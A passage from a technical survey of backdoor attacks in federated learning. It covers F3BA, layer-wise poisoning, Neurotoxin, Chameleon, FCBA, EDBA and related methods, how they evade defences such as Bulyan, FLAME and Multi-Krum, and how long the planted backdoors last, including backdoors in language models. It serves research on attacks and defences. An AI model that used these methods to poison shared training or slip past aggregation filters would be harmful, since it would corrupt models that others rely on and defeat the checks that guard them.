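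The candidate weights in this example are small, but F3BA's default score often selects large ones. Suppose weight 1 had fallen from 0.85 to 0.80. Its score would be −0.05 × 0.80 = −0.04, the lowest of the four. If the trigger were −1 at that position, flipping the weight would raise the response by 1.6, ten times the gain above. The flip would also change a single weight by 1.6 in one round, which a server looking for outliers might notice.

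Fang and Chen therefore offer a second criterion that ignores the sign of the score and picks the weights whose scores are closest to zero. These weights are small, have barely changed, or both. This criterion produces a weaker but less visible backdoor than the default.

### Tuning the trigger to the edited filters

The full version of F3BA also optimises the trigger, a 3 × 3 pixel square on CIFAR-10 and 4 × 4 on Tiny-ImageNet. In each of ten iterations, the client flips the signs of the first layer's candidate weights to match the current trigger. It then adjusts the trigger's pixels to increase the difference between the layer's outputs with and without the trigger. This may change some of the trigger's signs, so the next iteration flips the weights again to match.

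A3FL tunes its trigger until the model gives the target label. F3BA tunes its trigger only to activate the first layer strongly, and later training links the trigger to the label. In F3BA, each malicious client tunes its own trigger, and Fang and Chen tested the global model with the average of these triggers. Individual clients' triggers, tested separately, worked about as well, with success rates between 96% and 100%.

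*Venomancer* (2024) classifies F3BA, A3FL and IBA as trigger-optimisation attacks. It also likens F3BA's choice of weights to that of Neurotoxin, which uses weights honest clients seldom change. The comparison fits F3BA's second criterion better than its default one, which can select weights that have just changed a lot.

### F3BA against seven defences

Fang and Chen compared F3BA with DBA and Neurotoxin, training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet with non-IID data. In the main experiments, 4 of 20 clients were malicious and the server chose participants at random. The table lists six of the defences and the clean accuracy of each without an attack.

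| Server rule | What it does | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No defence | 71.7% | 37.8% |
| FedDF | Trains the global model to imitate the clients' combined predictions | 70.0% | 37.0% |
| FedRAD | Does the same, but favours clients whose predictions are often the median | 68.6% | 35.9% |
| FedMV pruning | Deletes filters according to clients' rankings and removes extreme weights | 63.3% | 32.1% |
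| Bulyan | Selects updates, then trims each weight | 61.0% | 28.9% |
| Robust learning rate | Reverses the step for weights on which too few clients agree | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| DeepSight | Filters out clusters of suspicious updates | 64.3% | 31.1% |

FedDF, FedRAD and pruning try to clean the global model instead of rejecting updates. On CIFAR-10, DBA, Neurotoxin and F3BA all got past these defences. On Tiny-ImageNet, the success of DBA and Neurotoxin soon declined as honest updates accumulated, while F3BA kept working. Pruning also caused sudden drops in clean accuracy because it removed some weights that were important to the main task.

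The robust learning rate failed because F3BA flips too few weights to cause much more disagreement among clients. Under F3BA, the server reversed about as many weights as it would have without an attack, while DBA caused many more reversals. DeepSight failed because its clusters were unstable when clients' data differed greatly.

Bulyan was harder to beat. To tolerate f malicious clients among n, it selects n − 2f updates and then averages, for each weight, the n − 4f values nearest the median. With 20 clients and f = 4, it averages only 4 of the 20 values submitted for each weight. F3BA's default criterion failed because Bulyan is likely to discard a large flipped weight. The attack succeeded after Fang and Chen switched to the less visible criterion and increased the distance penalty.

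They then varied the number of malicious clients. Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so with 20 clients it can tolerate at most four.

| Malicious clients | Rounds | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | Tiny-ImageNet: clean accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 69.6% | 10.0% | 19.6% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 66.3% | 10.4% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
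| 4 | 50 | 57.3% | 37.2% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 63.3% | 61.2% | 25.7% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 50 | 55.0% | 16.7% | 15.7% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 100 | 61.0% | 80.9% | 22.7% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 50 | 51.7% | 99.3% | 10.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 100 | 56.8% | 88.9% | 19.0% | 100% |

With two attackers, the backdoor's success rate stayed near the 10% baseline on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it reached 10%, which is well above chance for 200 categories, and was still rising. With four attackers, a number Bulyan should tolerate, the backdoor worked most of the time after 100 rounds. The figures also fluctuate. On CIFAR-10, six attackers did worse than four at round 50, and eight did worse at round 100 than at round 50.

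The seventh defence, CRFL, is a form of certified smoothing that also clips the global model and adds noise to it during training. With a noise level of 0.001, F3BA reached almost 100% success on Tiny-ImageNet, while DBA and Neurotoxin failed. Stronger noise stopped F3BA in most rounds, but the model then lost nearly half of its clean accuracy compared with plain averaging. Fang and Chen still recommend Bulyan or CRFL where an operator can accept the lower accuracy.

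An appendix tests F3BA against SparseFed, a defense that lets only a limited number of weights change in each round. After 100 rounds, the attack's success rate was 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 83% on Tiny-ImageNet. The Tiny-ImageNet model was then only 11% accurate on clean images, so an operator would probably not have released it.

All of these tests used only 20 clients, and in most of them a fifth were malicious. Fang and Chen also tried 100 clients, 4 of them malicious, with 40 selected per round and plain averaging. The larger share of honest clients slowed F3BA but did not stop it. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 12% after 25 rounds to 75% after 100, and it reached 60% on Tiny-ImageNet. DBA ended at 24% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on Tiny-ImageNet.

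### How much the flips contribute

To separate the parts of F3BA, Fang and Chen added them one at a time with CRFL as the defence:

| | Training only | Training and flipping | Training, flipping and trigger optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 rounds | 86.95% | 88.90% | 99.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 rounds | 84.45% | 85.58% | 98.79% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 50 rounds | 50.81% | 71.41% | 98.77% |

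Flipping raised the success rate by only one or two percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by about 21 points on Tiny-ImageNet, so it can help considerably where training alone is less effective. Trigger optimisation made a larger difference in every row.

The experiment does not test trigger optimisation without flipping, so flipping may add little once the trigger is well tuned. A3FL, which tunes its trigger without flipping any weights, was very successful with a single malicious client. The results also cover only one defence, and the value of flipping could differ under a rule such as Bulyan.

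Every version in the table includes training on triggered data. In F3BA, editing is an addition to training and not a substitute for it.

Other attacks come closer to pure editing. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports that, outside federated learning, the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote working backdoors into the tested networks without any training. For federated learning, the best evidence comes from *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which tested an older attack called subnet replacement. This attack overwrites a narrow path through the network, from input to output, with weights that respond only to the trigger. It changes about 3% of the weights and requires no knowledge of the others.

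With 10% of clients malicious, subnet replacement reached an average success rate of 97% to 98% under plain averaging, so an attacker can edit weights instead of training locally when the server has no defense. Under Multi-Krum and FLAME, the success rate fell below 5%. The edit covers few weights, but it changes them so much that the submitted model is far from the honest ones and therefore conspicuous.

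### Finding the layers that hold the backdoor

Zhuang and colleagues based their attack on an experiment with a five-layer image classifier. They trained one copy on clean data and another on triggered data, then swapped layers between them. Replacing most layers of the backdoored copy with clean ones did not affect the backdoor. Replacing the first fully connected layer disabled it, and moving that layer's weights alone into the clean copy transferred it.

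They call such layers backdoor-critical. A malicious client can find them on its own device:

1. It trains the global model on clean data to obtain a clean model, then trains that model further on triggered data to obtain a poisoned one.
2. It replaces one layer of the poisoned model at a time with the clean version, and ranks the layers by how much each replacement lowers the attack success rate.
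3. It copies poisoned layers into the clean model in that order, until the clean model reaches 95% of the poisoned model's success rate.

For example, if the poisoned model succeeds on 96% of triggered images, the search stops once the mixed model succeeds on about 91%. The third step matters because several layers may hold a backdoor jointly, which testing each layer alone could miss.

The critical layers vary with the network and the trigger. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, about 9% of layers were critical for a fixed pattern, 7% for a photo filter applied to the whole image, and 41% for a trigger that varies from image to image. The final layer was critical for all the fixed patterns tested but not for the photo filter. Deeper layers were more often critical than early ones, perhaps because they combine simple features into recognisable objects. In the language models BERT and DistilBERT,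 the critical layers were mainly parts of the attention mechanism near the output and did not include the final layer.

### Submitting a mostly clean model

In layer-wise poisoning, the client uploads a model that is clean except in the critical layers. The attacker first averages the clean models that its various clients have trained. It then builds the upload as follows, for λ between 0 and 1:

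critical layers: λ × poisoned layer + (1 − λ) × average clean layer

all other layers: average clean layer

Here λ controls how strong the poison is and is unrelated to the λ in the training loss. Zhuang and colleagues set it to 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST. Before uploading, the attacker runs its own copy of a filter such as FLAME or Multi-Krum, using its clean models to stand in for those of honest clients. If the copy rejects the poisoned model, the attacker restores some of the critical layers to their clean state and tries again.

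The experiments had 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. Each round used 10 clients, including exactly one attacker. The table shows how often the server accepted an update when clients had non-IID data. The last column gives the rate for honest clients during layer-wise poisoning.

| Network and filter | Ordinary triggered training | DBA | Layer-wise poisoning | Honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
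| VGG-19, Multi-Krum | 10.1% | 0.5% | 91.0% | 34.3% |
| VGG-19, FLAME | 16.6% | 12.3% | 93.0% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-18, Multi-Krum | 3.0% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-18, FLAME | 5.6% | 3.5% | 93.0% | 59.4% |
| Small network, Multi-Krum | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.1% | 35.8% |
| Small network, FLAME | 0.3% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 55.7% |

Multi-Krum accepted 4 of 10 updates per round in these tests, so an update that looked like all the others would be accepted 40% of the time. The poisoned update was accepted much more often. The averaging probably explains this, because an average of several clean models lies nearer the centre of the group than most individual honest models do, and these filters select updates near the centre.

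High acceptance led to high attack success. On ResNet-18, the attack's average success rate was 90% under both Multi-Krum and FLAME, while ordinary training on triggered data averaged 4% and 7%. On VGG-19, the attack averaged 76% under Multi-Krum and 61% under FLAME, while ordinary triggered training averaged 8% under each. Without a defence, the attack could be less effective than ordinary triggered training. On the small network, it succeeded 79% of the time, while ordinary triggered training succeeded almost every time.

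The attack had mixed effects on clean accuracy, although Zhuang and colleagues describe it as leaving the main task unharmed. Under FLAME, clean accuracy was about 5 points lower on ResNet-18 and 6 points lower on VGG-19 than with the ordinary attack. Under Multi-Krum, it was 2 points lower on ResNet-18 but 10 points higher on VGG-19.

A control experiment tested whether the choice of layers mattered. The attacker poisoned the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers, and FLAME accepted 98.5% of these updates. On VGG-19 the backdoor worked only 3% of the time, compared with 84% when the attacker poisoned the critical layers. On ResNet-18 the difference was smaller, 46% compared with 90%, so that network's other layers can also carry much of the backdoor.

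Another test removed the attack's two techniques for evading filters, which were averaging the clean models and dropping layers that a simulated filter rejects. On ResNet-18 with non-IID data, the acceptance rate for malicious updates fell from 93% to 52%. Attack success fell only from 91% to 88%, since an attacker took part in every round and about half the malicious updates still got through.

An attacker might instead poison the whole model and add a distance penalty. Zhuang and colleagues tried this with three penalty strengths. Multi-Krum rejected every update, but against FLAME the best setting reached 94% success, slightly more than layer-wise poisoning. Whole-model attacks can beat Multi-Krum in other circumstances. IBA, which uses tuned triggers and projected updates, reached 97% success against it.

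### Reversing the update in advance

The robust learning rate reverses steps instead of rejecting updates, so Zhuang and colleagues counter it with layer-wise flipping. This attack flips the sign of the change to a weight, rather than the sign of the weight itself as F3BA does. If the backdoor requires a weight to rise by 0.02, the client submits a fall of 0.02 and relies on the server to reverse it.

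The method works only if the server reverses the flipped updates. On the small network with non-IID data, it raised attack success to 66%, from 15% for ordinary triggered training, while layer-wise poisoning succeeded 0% of the time. On VGG-19 and ResNet-18, the server did not reverse the updates to the relevant weights, so they pushed the model away from the backdoor and success stayed below 1%. Ordinary layer-wise poisoning succeeded 89% and 82% of the time on those two networks. An attacker who does not know how the defence will treat a given model could easily choose the wrong method.

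### Limits of layer-wise poisoning

Layer-wise poisoning still worked against FLAME and Multi-Krum when 2% of clients were malicious and one attacked every five rounds. It failed at 1%, with one attack every ten rounds. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this failure to dilution by averaging. Rescaling the malicious updates could in principle compensate, but they acknowledge that strict distance-based filters may block updates scaled by a large factor. The attack therefore avoids detection but needs frequent participation. It also failed against Multi-Krum when clients' data was extremely uneven, although the model learned little of its main task in those runs either.

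Searching for critical layers adds work for the client, which has to train two models to convergence and test many mixtures of them. An attacker can reuse an earlier search, but the result goes out of date. When the attacker searched only in the first round, the success rate under plain averaging was 38%, versus about 95% when it searched every round.

A server that knows about the attack could filter each layer separately. Zhuang and colleagues built a version of Multi-Krum that does this, and the attack still succeeded 87% to 95% of the time with IID data and 52% to 64% with non-IID data. The poisoned final layer of ResNet-18 stood out, but the poisoned convolutional layers were close to those from honest clients and passed the filter.

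FLIP, a defence in which clients reconstruct likely triggers and train the model to ignore them, did better and reduced the success of the standard attack. The attacker then rescaled the critical layers by setting λ to 5, which brought the average success rate back to about 60%. The rate swung widely as honest clients repeatedly unlearned the backdoor. Adding Multi-Krum to FLIP stopped ordinary rescaling but not this combination of rescaling and layer selection.

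### The Layer Smoothing Attack

A poisoned layer may not work properly inside a clean model, because it learned to process the outputs of other poisoned layers. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Layer Smoothing Attack. The client finds the critical layers by the same search and inserts their poisoned versions into its clean model. It then freezes all the other layers and trains the inserted ones on triggered data, so that they adapt to the clean layers around them. Finally, it blends the result with an average clean model, as in layer-wise poisoning.

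On ResNet-18, FLAME accepted 89.5% of the smoothed updates but only 57% of those from layer-wise poisoning. This looks like a large improvement, but Zhuang and colleagues had reported 93% for layer-wise poisoning under the same filter. The advantage therefore depends on a rerun in which the older attack did much worse than in its original publication. Attack success shows a similar problem:

| Network and filter | Layer-wise poisoning, original average | Layer-wise poisoning, rerun | Layer Smoothing Attack |
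|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FLAME | 90.2% | 82.1% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-18, Multi-Krum | 90.1% | 84.2% | 92.0% |
| VGG-19, FLAME | 60.7% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| VGG-19, Multi-Krum | 75.9% | 56.8% | 88.1% |
| Small network, FLAME | 74.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| Small network, Multi-Krum | 74.9% | 70.8% | 75.3% |

Foroughi and colleagues say their figures come from the best run, whereas Zhuang and colleagues report averages of five. The figures Foroughi and colleagues give for ordinary triggered training and DBA match Zhuang and colleagues' averages almost exactly, so they probably come from that study. Comparing a best run with an average favors the new attack. Smoothing beat the rerun in all six rows, but by less than one point in two of them. On the small network, FLAME accepted 97% of smoothed updates and 46.5% of the older attack's, yet the backdoors worked almost equally well.

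Foroughi and colleagues also found that, under FLAME, it made little difference if the attacker searched for critical layers less often. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 38% result above, because their attacker still repeated the search at intervals.

### Defences tested on layer attacks

In *FedBAP*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that runs mainly on the clients. Halfway through training, each client searches for the smallest patch of pixels that can make the model assign images to a single category, since a backdoor makes such a patch unusually small. The server averages the clients' results to estimate where the trigger is. Each client then fills that area with a pattern that strongly disturbs the model, and trains on the altered images with their correct labels. If the pattern's effect weakens, the server has the clients strengthen it.

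Yan and colleagues tested layer-wise poisoning against this and other defences, with 10% of clients malicious and random selection. These are the average attack success rates over the last 20 rounds, with non-IID data:

| Defence | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 85.1% | 76.6% |
| Krum | 94.0% | 2.3% | 64.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 20.5% | 61.8% | 91.4% |
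| FLTrust | 29.3% | 6.0% | 42.5% |
| Robust learning rate | 3.6% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| FLAME | 95.6% | 71.5% | 86.7% |
| FLIP | 8.6% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| FedBAP | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

FLAME failed here as it did in the original study, but other results differ. Against the robust learning rate defence, Zhuang and colleagues reported attack success rates of 82% on ResNet-18 and 89% on VGG-19, compared with 4% and 7% here. Against Multi-Krum on ResNet-18, they reported 90%, compared with 21% here. Their attacker took part in every round, whereas random selection here leaves about a third of rounds without an attacker, which may explain part of the gap. The attack does not reliably beat these two defences.

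Clean accuracy was also much lower under layer-wise poisoning than under ordinary triggered training. With no defence, ResNet-18 reached 75% on CIFAR-10 under layer-wise poisoning and 86% under triggered training, a difference an operator might notice. A similar gap remained when FedBAP suppressed the backdoor, so part of it may come from how Yan and colleagues set up these runs.

FedBAP kept average attack success below 6% even when 40% of clients were malicious. For that test, however, Yan and colleagues raised the setting that controls how fast the defence strengthens its pattern, and chose a different value for each of the two more sophisticated attacks, which an operator could not do without knowing which attack to expect. The rescaled variant that got past FLIP would be a harder test, because FedBAP also depends on training against a reconstructed trigger. FedBAP's server only needs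 averages from the clients, so the method could in principle work with secure aggregation.

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, use critical layers for defense. In each round, the server measures how much the directions of clients' updates differ in each layer and picks the five layers where they differ most. It groups clients by those layers alone, then runs a second check to readmit honest clients it wrongly flagged. The server keeps the remaining suspects' updates but replaces their critical layers with those of the most similar trusted client, and gives the result a reduced weight of 0.3.

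FedSurrogate kept attack success below 2.1% on four image datasets, with 20 clients taking part in every round, 4 of them malicious. It wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with about 32% for FLAME. Abacha and colleagues tested it against ordinary triggered training, DBA and Neurotoxin, but not against F3BA, layer-wise poisoning or the Layer Smoothing Attack, which are harder cases for this approach. FedSurrogate relies on the backdoor being in the layers where clients' updates differ most, but the poisoned convolutional layers in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments differed little from honest ones.

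## How long a backdoor lasts after the attack stops

A backdoor usually fades once the attacker stops taking part. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced the global model in a single round, the attack success rate declined from almost 100% over the 95 honest rounds that followed. The backdoor for cars in front of striped walls faded more slowly than the one for green cars. In the word-prediction task, the backdoor that completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep" was one of the quicker ones to fade, though it still worked more than 20 rounds later.

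### Why honest rounds erase a backdoor

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) explains why backdoors fade using the example of a backdoor that depends on a single weight, which the attacker has raised. Any later honest update that lowers this weight may undo the backdoor, so the backdoor is less likely to survive as more rounds pass. A backdoor should therefore last longer in weights that honest clients seldom change.

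Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up about 94% of the weights in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction model. Honest clients seldom change the embeddings of rare words, so a backdoor tied to a rare phrase stays largely undisturbed after the attack stops.

The image classifier had no such protection. Its attack success rate dropped soon after the attack and later rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the low learning rate the attacker used to find a backdoored model close to the global one. Most models near that backdoored model lacked the backdoor, so honest clients, with their higher learning rate, first moved the global model to one without it. Later rounds often led to a different model that had the backdoor. A higher malicious learning rate avoids the drop but makes the update easier to notice.

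How long a backdoor lasts depends on honest clients' data as well as their weights. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, replaced the global model with one that classified cars in front of striped walls as birds, then removed one kind of image at a time from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed the other images of cars, and faded sooner when they removed the images of birds. Removing any other category made very little difference.

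Ordinary car images look like the triggered images but have a different label, so training on them makes the model more likely to classify triggered images as cars again. Dai and Li call the ordinary car images interferers. They call bird images facilitators, because birds already have the label the attacker wants and training on them helps preserve the backdoor. Honest clients can therefore prolong a backdoor even if they have no triggered images.

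The backdoor also faded sooner when Dai and Li put more triggered images in each of the attacker's training batches. A model trained on few ordinary cars during the attack does not learn to tell them apart from the triggered ones, so later honest training on cars conflicts with the backdoor.

### Measuring persistence

Lian and colleagues define persistence as the attack success rate t rounds after the last malicious update, with only honest updates in between. They also want researchers to report clean accuracy for the same round, to rule out a general collapse of the model. Of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoors they reviewed, 12 reported no attack-free period.

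The success rate during an attack doesn't measure how long a backdoor will last afterward, because the attacker keeps renewing the backdoor while honest clients erase it. A backdoor that would vanish within 20 rounds can look permanent if the attacker returns every ten. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary attack reached 100% success after 40 malicious rounds, but the rate fell below 50% just 11 rounds after the attacker left.

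Ranking attacks when the poisoning stops can also be misleading. In Lian and colleagues' audit, DBA's split trigger nearly matched the full one on CIFAR-10 when the attack ended, but fell behind during the later rounds without poisoning.

Another common measure is lifespan, the number of rounds for which the success rate stays above a threshold, usually 50%. Zhang and colleagues' text defines it as the first round in which the rate drops below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round in which the rate is above it. The two rounds can be far apart if the rate dips and recovers, as it did in the 2018 image experiments. A classifier with two labels may give the attacker's label half the time by chance, so Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for such tasks, to 75% according to their text and 60% according to their tables.

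### Neurotoxin: avoiding the weights that honest clients change

Neurotoxin adds one step to ordinary malicious training. The attacker finds the k% of weights that changed most in the latest update to the global model. While training, it sets the gradient for those weights to zero, so the backdoor has to form in the others.

Suppose the last honest change to four weights was (0.30, −0.02, 0.01, 0.25), and the attacker's next step would be (0.10, 0.08, −0.06, 0.12). With k = 50%, the attacker blocks the half of the weights that changed most, the first and fourth, and takes the step (0, 0.08, −0.06, 0). The two blocked weights account for over 99% of the squared length of the honest change. Real updates are also concentrated in a small share of the weights, so an attacker can avoid most of the honest change with a small k.

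In the main test, Zhang and colleagues used a next-word model trained across 8,000 clients, with 10 taking part in each round, and used norm clipping as a defence. They trained the model to add insults to sentences about nationalities, skin colours and roads in particular countries. The table gives lifespans in rounds, with k = 5% for Neurotoxin.

| Backdoor and attack | 40 malicious rounds | 60 malicious rounds | 80 malicious rounds | 100 malicious rounds |
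|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities, ordinary | 11 | 18 | 44 | 55 |
| Nationalities, Neurotoxin | 67 | 110 | 197 | 235 |
| Skin colours, ordinary | 17 | 25 | 78 | 108 |
| Skin colours, Neurotoxin | 70 | 105 | 123 | 173 |
| Roads, ordinary | 18 | 63 | 124 | 159 |
| Roads, Neurotoxin | 54 | 147 | 235 | 173 |

Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted longer in every case, but their relative advantage was smaller after long attacks. How long they lasted also depended on k. After 80 malicious rounds, the skin-colour backdoor lasted 187 rounds with k = 3% but only 22 with k = 15%, compared with 78 for the ordinary attack. Blocking too many weights makes the backdoor hard to learn.

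On CIFAR-10, a backdoor that mislabelled one ordinary category lasted 116 rounds without Neurotoxin and 279 with it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the lifespan rose from 943 rounds to 1,723. Each honest client holds fewer images of the affected category in CIFAR-100, which probably explains why the backdoor lasted so long there even without Neurotoxin. Neurotoxin added little where backdoors were already easy to plant, as in film reviews and in GPT-2, a language model with 120 million weights.

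Adding weak noise at the server cut the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of the ordinary attack's from 17 to 13. Noise disturbs all weights equally, including those that honest clients leave alone. Neurotoxin puts its backdoor in those weights, so noise shortens its lifespan more. SparseFed, which updates only the weights with the largest changes, weakened Neurotoxin but did not stop it.

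Zhang and colleagues' weakest attacker supplied only 40 of about 22,000 updates, or 0.2%, but took part in 40 consecutive rounds. If clients were selected at random, an attacker would need to control about 800 of the 8,000 clients to average one malicious update per round. When the attacker sent the same 40 updates over alternate rounds, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 51 rounds instead of 70, and the ordinary attack's lasted 11 instead of 17. With 100 clients per round and 150 malicious rounds, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 154 rounds and the ordinary attack's lasted 56.

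### Chameleon: using related images

Dai and Li built Chameleon around their finding about cars and birds. The attacker splits the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a classifier, which assigns a label to the embedding. Training then has two stages:

1. The attacker trains the encoder with contrastive learning, which draws the embeddings of images with the same label together and pushes others apart. Triggered cars have the label "bird", so they move towards birds and away from ordinary cars.
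2. The attacker freezes the encoder and trains the classifier on the same mixture of clean and triggered images.

For an image i and another image s with the same label, the contrastive loss is, apart from a weighting factor:

−ln [exp(z_i · z_s / τ) / sum of exp(z_i · z_a / τ) over all other images a in the batch]

Here z is an embedding, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar images. Suppose a batch contains a triggered car, a bird and an ordinary car. If the triggered car's scaled similarity is 1 to the bird and 3 to the ordinary car, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.1. If training reverses the two similarities, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

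The uploaded model has the same structure as an honest one. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST with norm clipping, Chameleon's backdoors lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those of earlier attacks. The attacker controlled one client in each round of the attack period, as in most of the Neurotoxin tests.

Dai and Li also found that backdoors from earlier methods faded quickly in deeper image networks, while Chameleon's did not. Zhang and colleagues had observed the opposite trend in text, where ordinary backdoors lasted longer in GPT-2 than in a smaller model. Model size alone therefore doesn't predict how long a backdoor will last.

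### Anticipating later honest updates

Neurotoxin uses the last honest update as a guide to the next one. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, instead have the attacker simulate several future rounds:

1. The attacker starts with a candidate malicious model and averages it with a few simulated honest models, which it trains on batches of its own clean data.
2. It simulates further rounds in which only honest clients take part, up to k rounds in total.
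3. It adds up the errors on clean and triggered data after each simulated round.
4. It computes how changing the candidate would affect this sum, adjusts the candidate, and repeats the process with new batches.

The attacker thus minimises the following quantity:

sum over i = 1 to k of [clean error of G_(t+i) + triggered error of G_(t+i)]

In this attack, the attacker favors changes that still work after simulated honest training, whereas ordinary malicious training optimizes only the model about to be submitted. The simulation needs little data. On CIFAR-10, 100 images were enough for a strong attack when honest clients had 500 each, although more images helped. Replacing the clean images with random noise did not work.

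In the main tests, the attacker took part in randomly chosen rounds among the first 500, with 50 rounds for Reddit and 100 for the other tasks. Each round had 10 clients, so 100 attacks made up 2% of the updates in the first 500 rounds and 0.5% over the full 2,000. The server clipped updates. The table shows the average attack success rate in the rounds after the last attack, over five runs.

| Task | Ordinary attack | Anticipating attack |
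|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment140 | 26.9% | 29.9% |

In one CIFAR-10 run, the anticipating attack still succeeded 60% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% for the ordinary attack. The gain on Sentiment140 was small. The gain on non-IID CIFAR-10 was also small (68% compared with 64%) when the attacker took part in every round of a limited period, so anticipation helps most when attacks are sporadic.

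Wen and colleagues tried simulating up to 11 rounds. Simulating more rounds made the backdoor take hold faster, but simulating nine gave the highest success at the end of training. With more than 20 clients per round, 100 attacks were no longer enough. Krum, Multi-Krum and the median largely stopped the attack but noticeably reduced clean accuracy. The trimmed mean reduced it less but only made the backdoor less durable.

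### FCBA: combinations of trigger pieces

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, present the full-combination backdoor attack, or FCBA. Like DBA, it divides a trigger into four pieces, but it gives each malicious client a different combination of one, two or three pieces. There are 2^4 − 2 = 14 such combinations, so the attack uses 14 clients. Each submits one update, scaled up by a factor of 100, after the global model has converged. Liu and colleagues then measured the success rate of the complete trigger after 120 honest rounds:

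| Dataset | DBA | FCBA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| German traffic signs | 0.95% | 57.8% |

DBA used four clients and four malicious updates. Liu and colleagues matched the total number of altered pixels by giving DBA seven times as many triggered images per batch, but this does not make up for having ten fewer updates than FCBA. When they had DBA's four clients submit updates over 14 rounds, this change alone made the backdoor last longer. Using 14 clients instead of four had no clear effect. Part of FCBA's advantage therefore comes from the additional rounds of poisoning.

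Lian and colleagues isolated the effect of the combinations by comparing two groups of 14 attackers, without rescaling. In one group the attackers used different combinations, and in the other they all used the full trigger. After 100 honest rounds, the group with combinations was ahead by 9.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and by 1.9 points on Fashion-MNIST. Going from one attacker to 14, all with the full trigger, added 58.2 and 83.4 points, respectively. The combinations seem to help a backdoor survive, but much less than the extra attackers do.

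Liu and colleagues found that tighter norm-clipping bounds reduced FCBA's attack success rate in the rounds after the attack and hardly affected clean accuracy. These results are more encouraging than their conclusion that existing defences are insufficient against FCBA.

### Separating the backdoor from the main task

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, attribute the fading of backdoors to overlap between the backdoor and the main task. Their attack, EDBA, tunes the trigger so that the model's output scores for the same image with and without the trigger differ as much as possible, as measured by cosine similarity. The client then trains on triggered images that carry the target label, using a distance penalty, and updates the trigger as the global model changes.

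For text, the attacker cannot adjust words by gradient descent, so it looks for the best positions for trigger words instead. It replaces one word at a time with a placeholder, ranks the positions by how much the output changes, and puts rare trigger words in the highest-ranked positions.

In a test on non-IID CIFAR-10 with FLAME as the defence, malicious clients took part until round 400 and then left. EDBA's success rate stayed high for over 1,000 rounds, while the rates for an ordinary fixed trigger and Neurotoxin gradually declined.

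The comparison doesn't show how much of this durability comes from poisoning, because Neurotoxin used a fixed pixel pattern, whereas EDBA tuned its trigger to the model. A tuned pattern might still fool the model after honest training.

### Combining and comparing the methods

Most of these techniques can work with more than one way of injecting a backdoor. Neurotoxin restricts which weights change during training on triggered data, and the attacker can still rescale the finished update. Zhang and colleagues also added it to the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, where it doubled the backdoor's lifespan. Chameleon changes only the local training, so the attacker can rescale the update afterward. The anticipating attack already scales its update up to the clipping bound. FCBA uses model replacement, but Lian and colleagues found that its combinations also work with unscaled updates, in which case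 the attacker only needs to change the training data.

Combining two durability methods does not always help. Wang and colleagues added EDBA's trigger to Neurotoxin and to A3FL, and both attacks became more successful and lasted longer. When Wen and colleagues combined anticipation with Neurotoxin, the injection was considerably slower and ended at about the same success rate as with anticipation alone.

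None of these studies compares all five methods on equal terms, and their headline figures come from different schedules and measures:

| Method | When the attacker took part | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | Usually 40 to 250 consecutive rounds | Rounds above a threshold |
| Chameleon | Every round of a fixed period | Rounds above a threshold |
| Anticipating attack | 50 or 100 random rounds out of 500 | Average success after the last attack |
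| FCBA | 14 rounds, with rescaled updates | Success after 120 honest rounds |
| EDBA | The first 400 rounds | Success over more than 1,000 later rounds |

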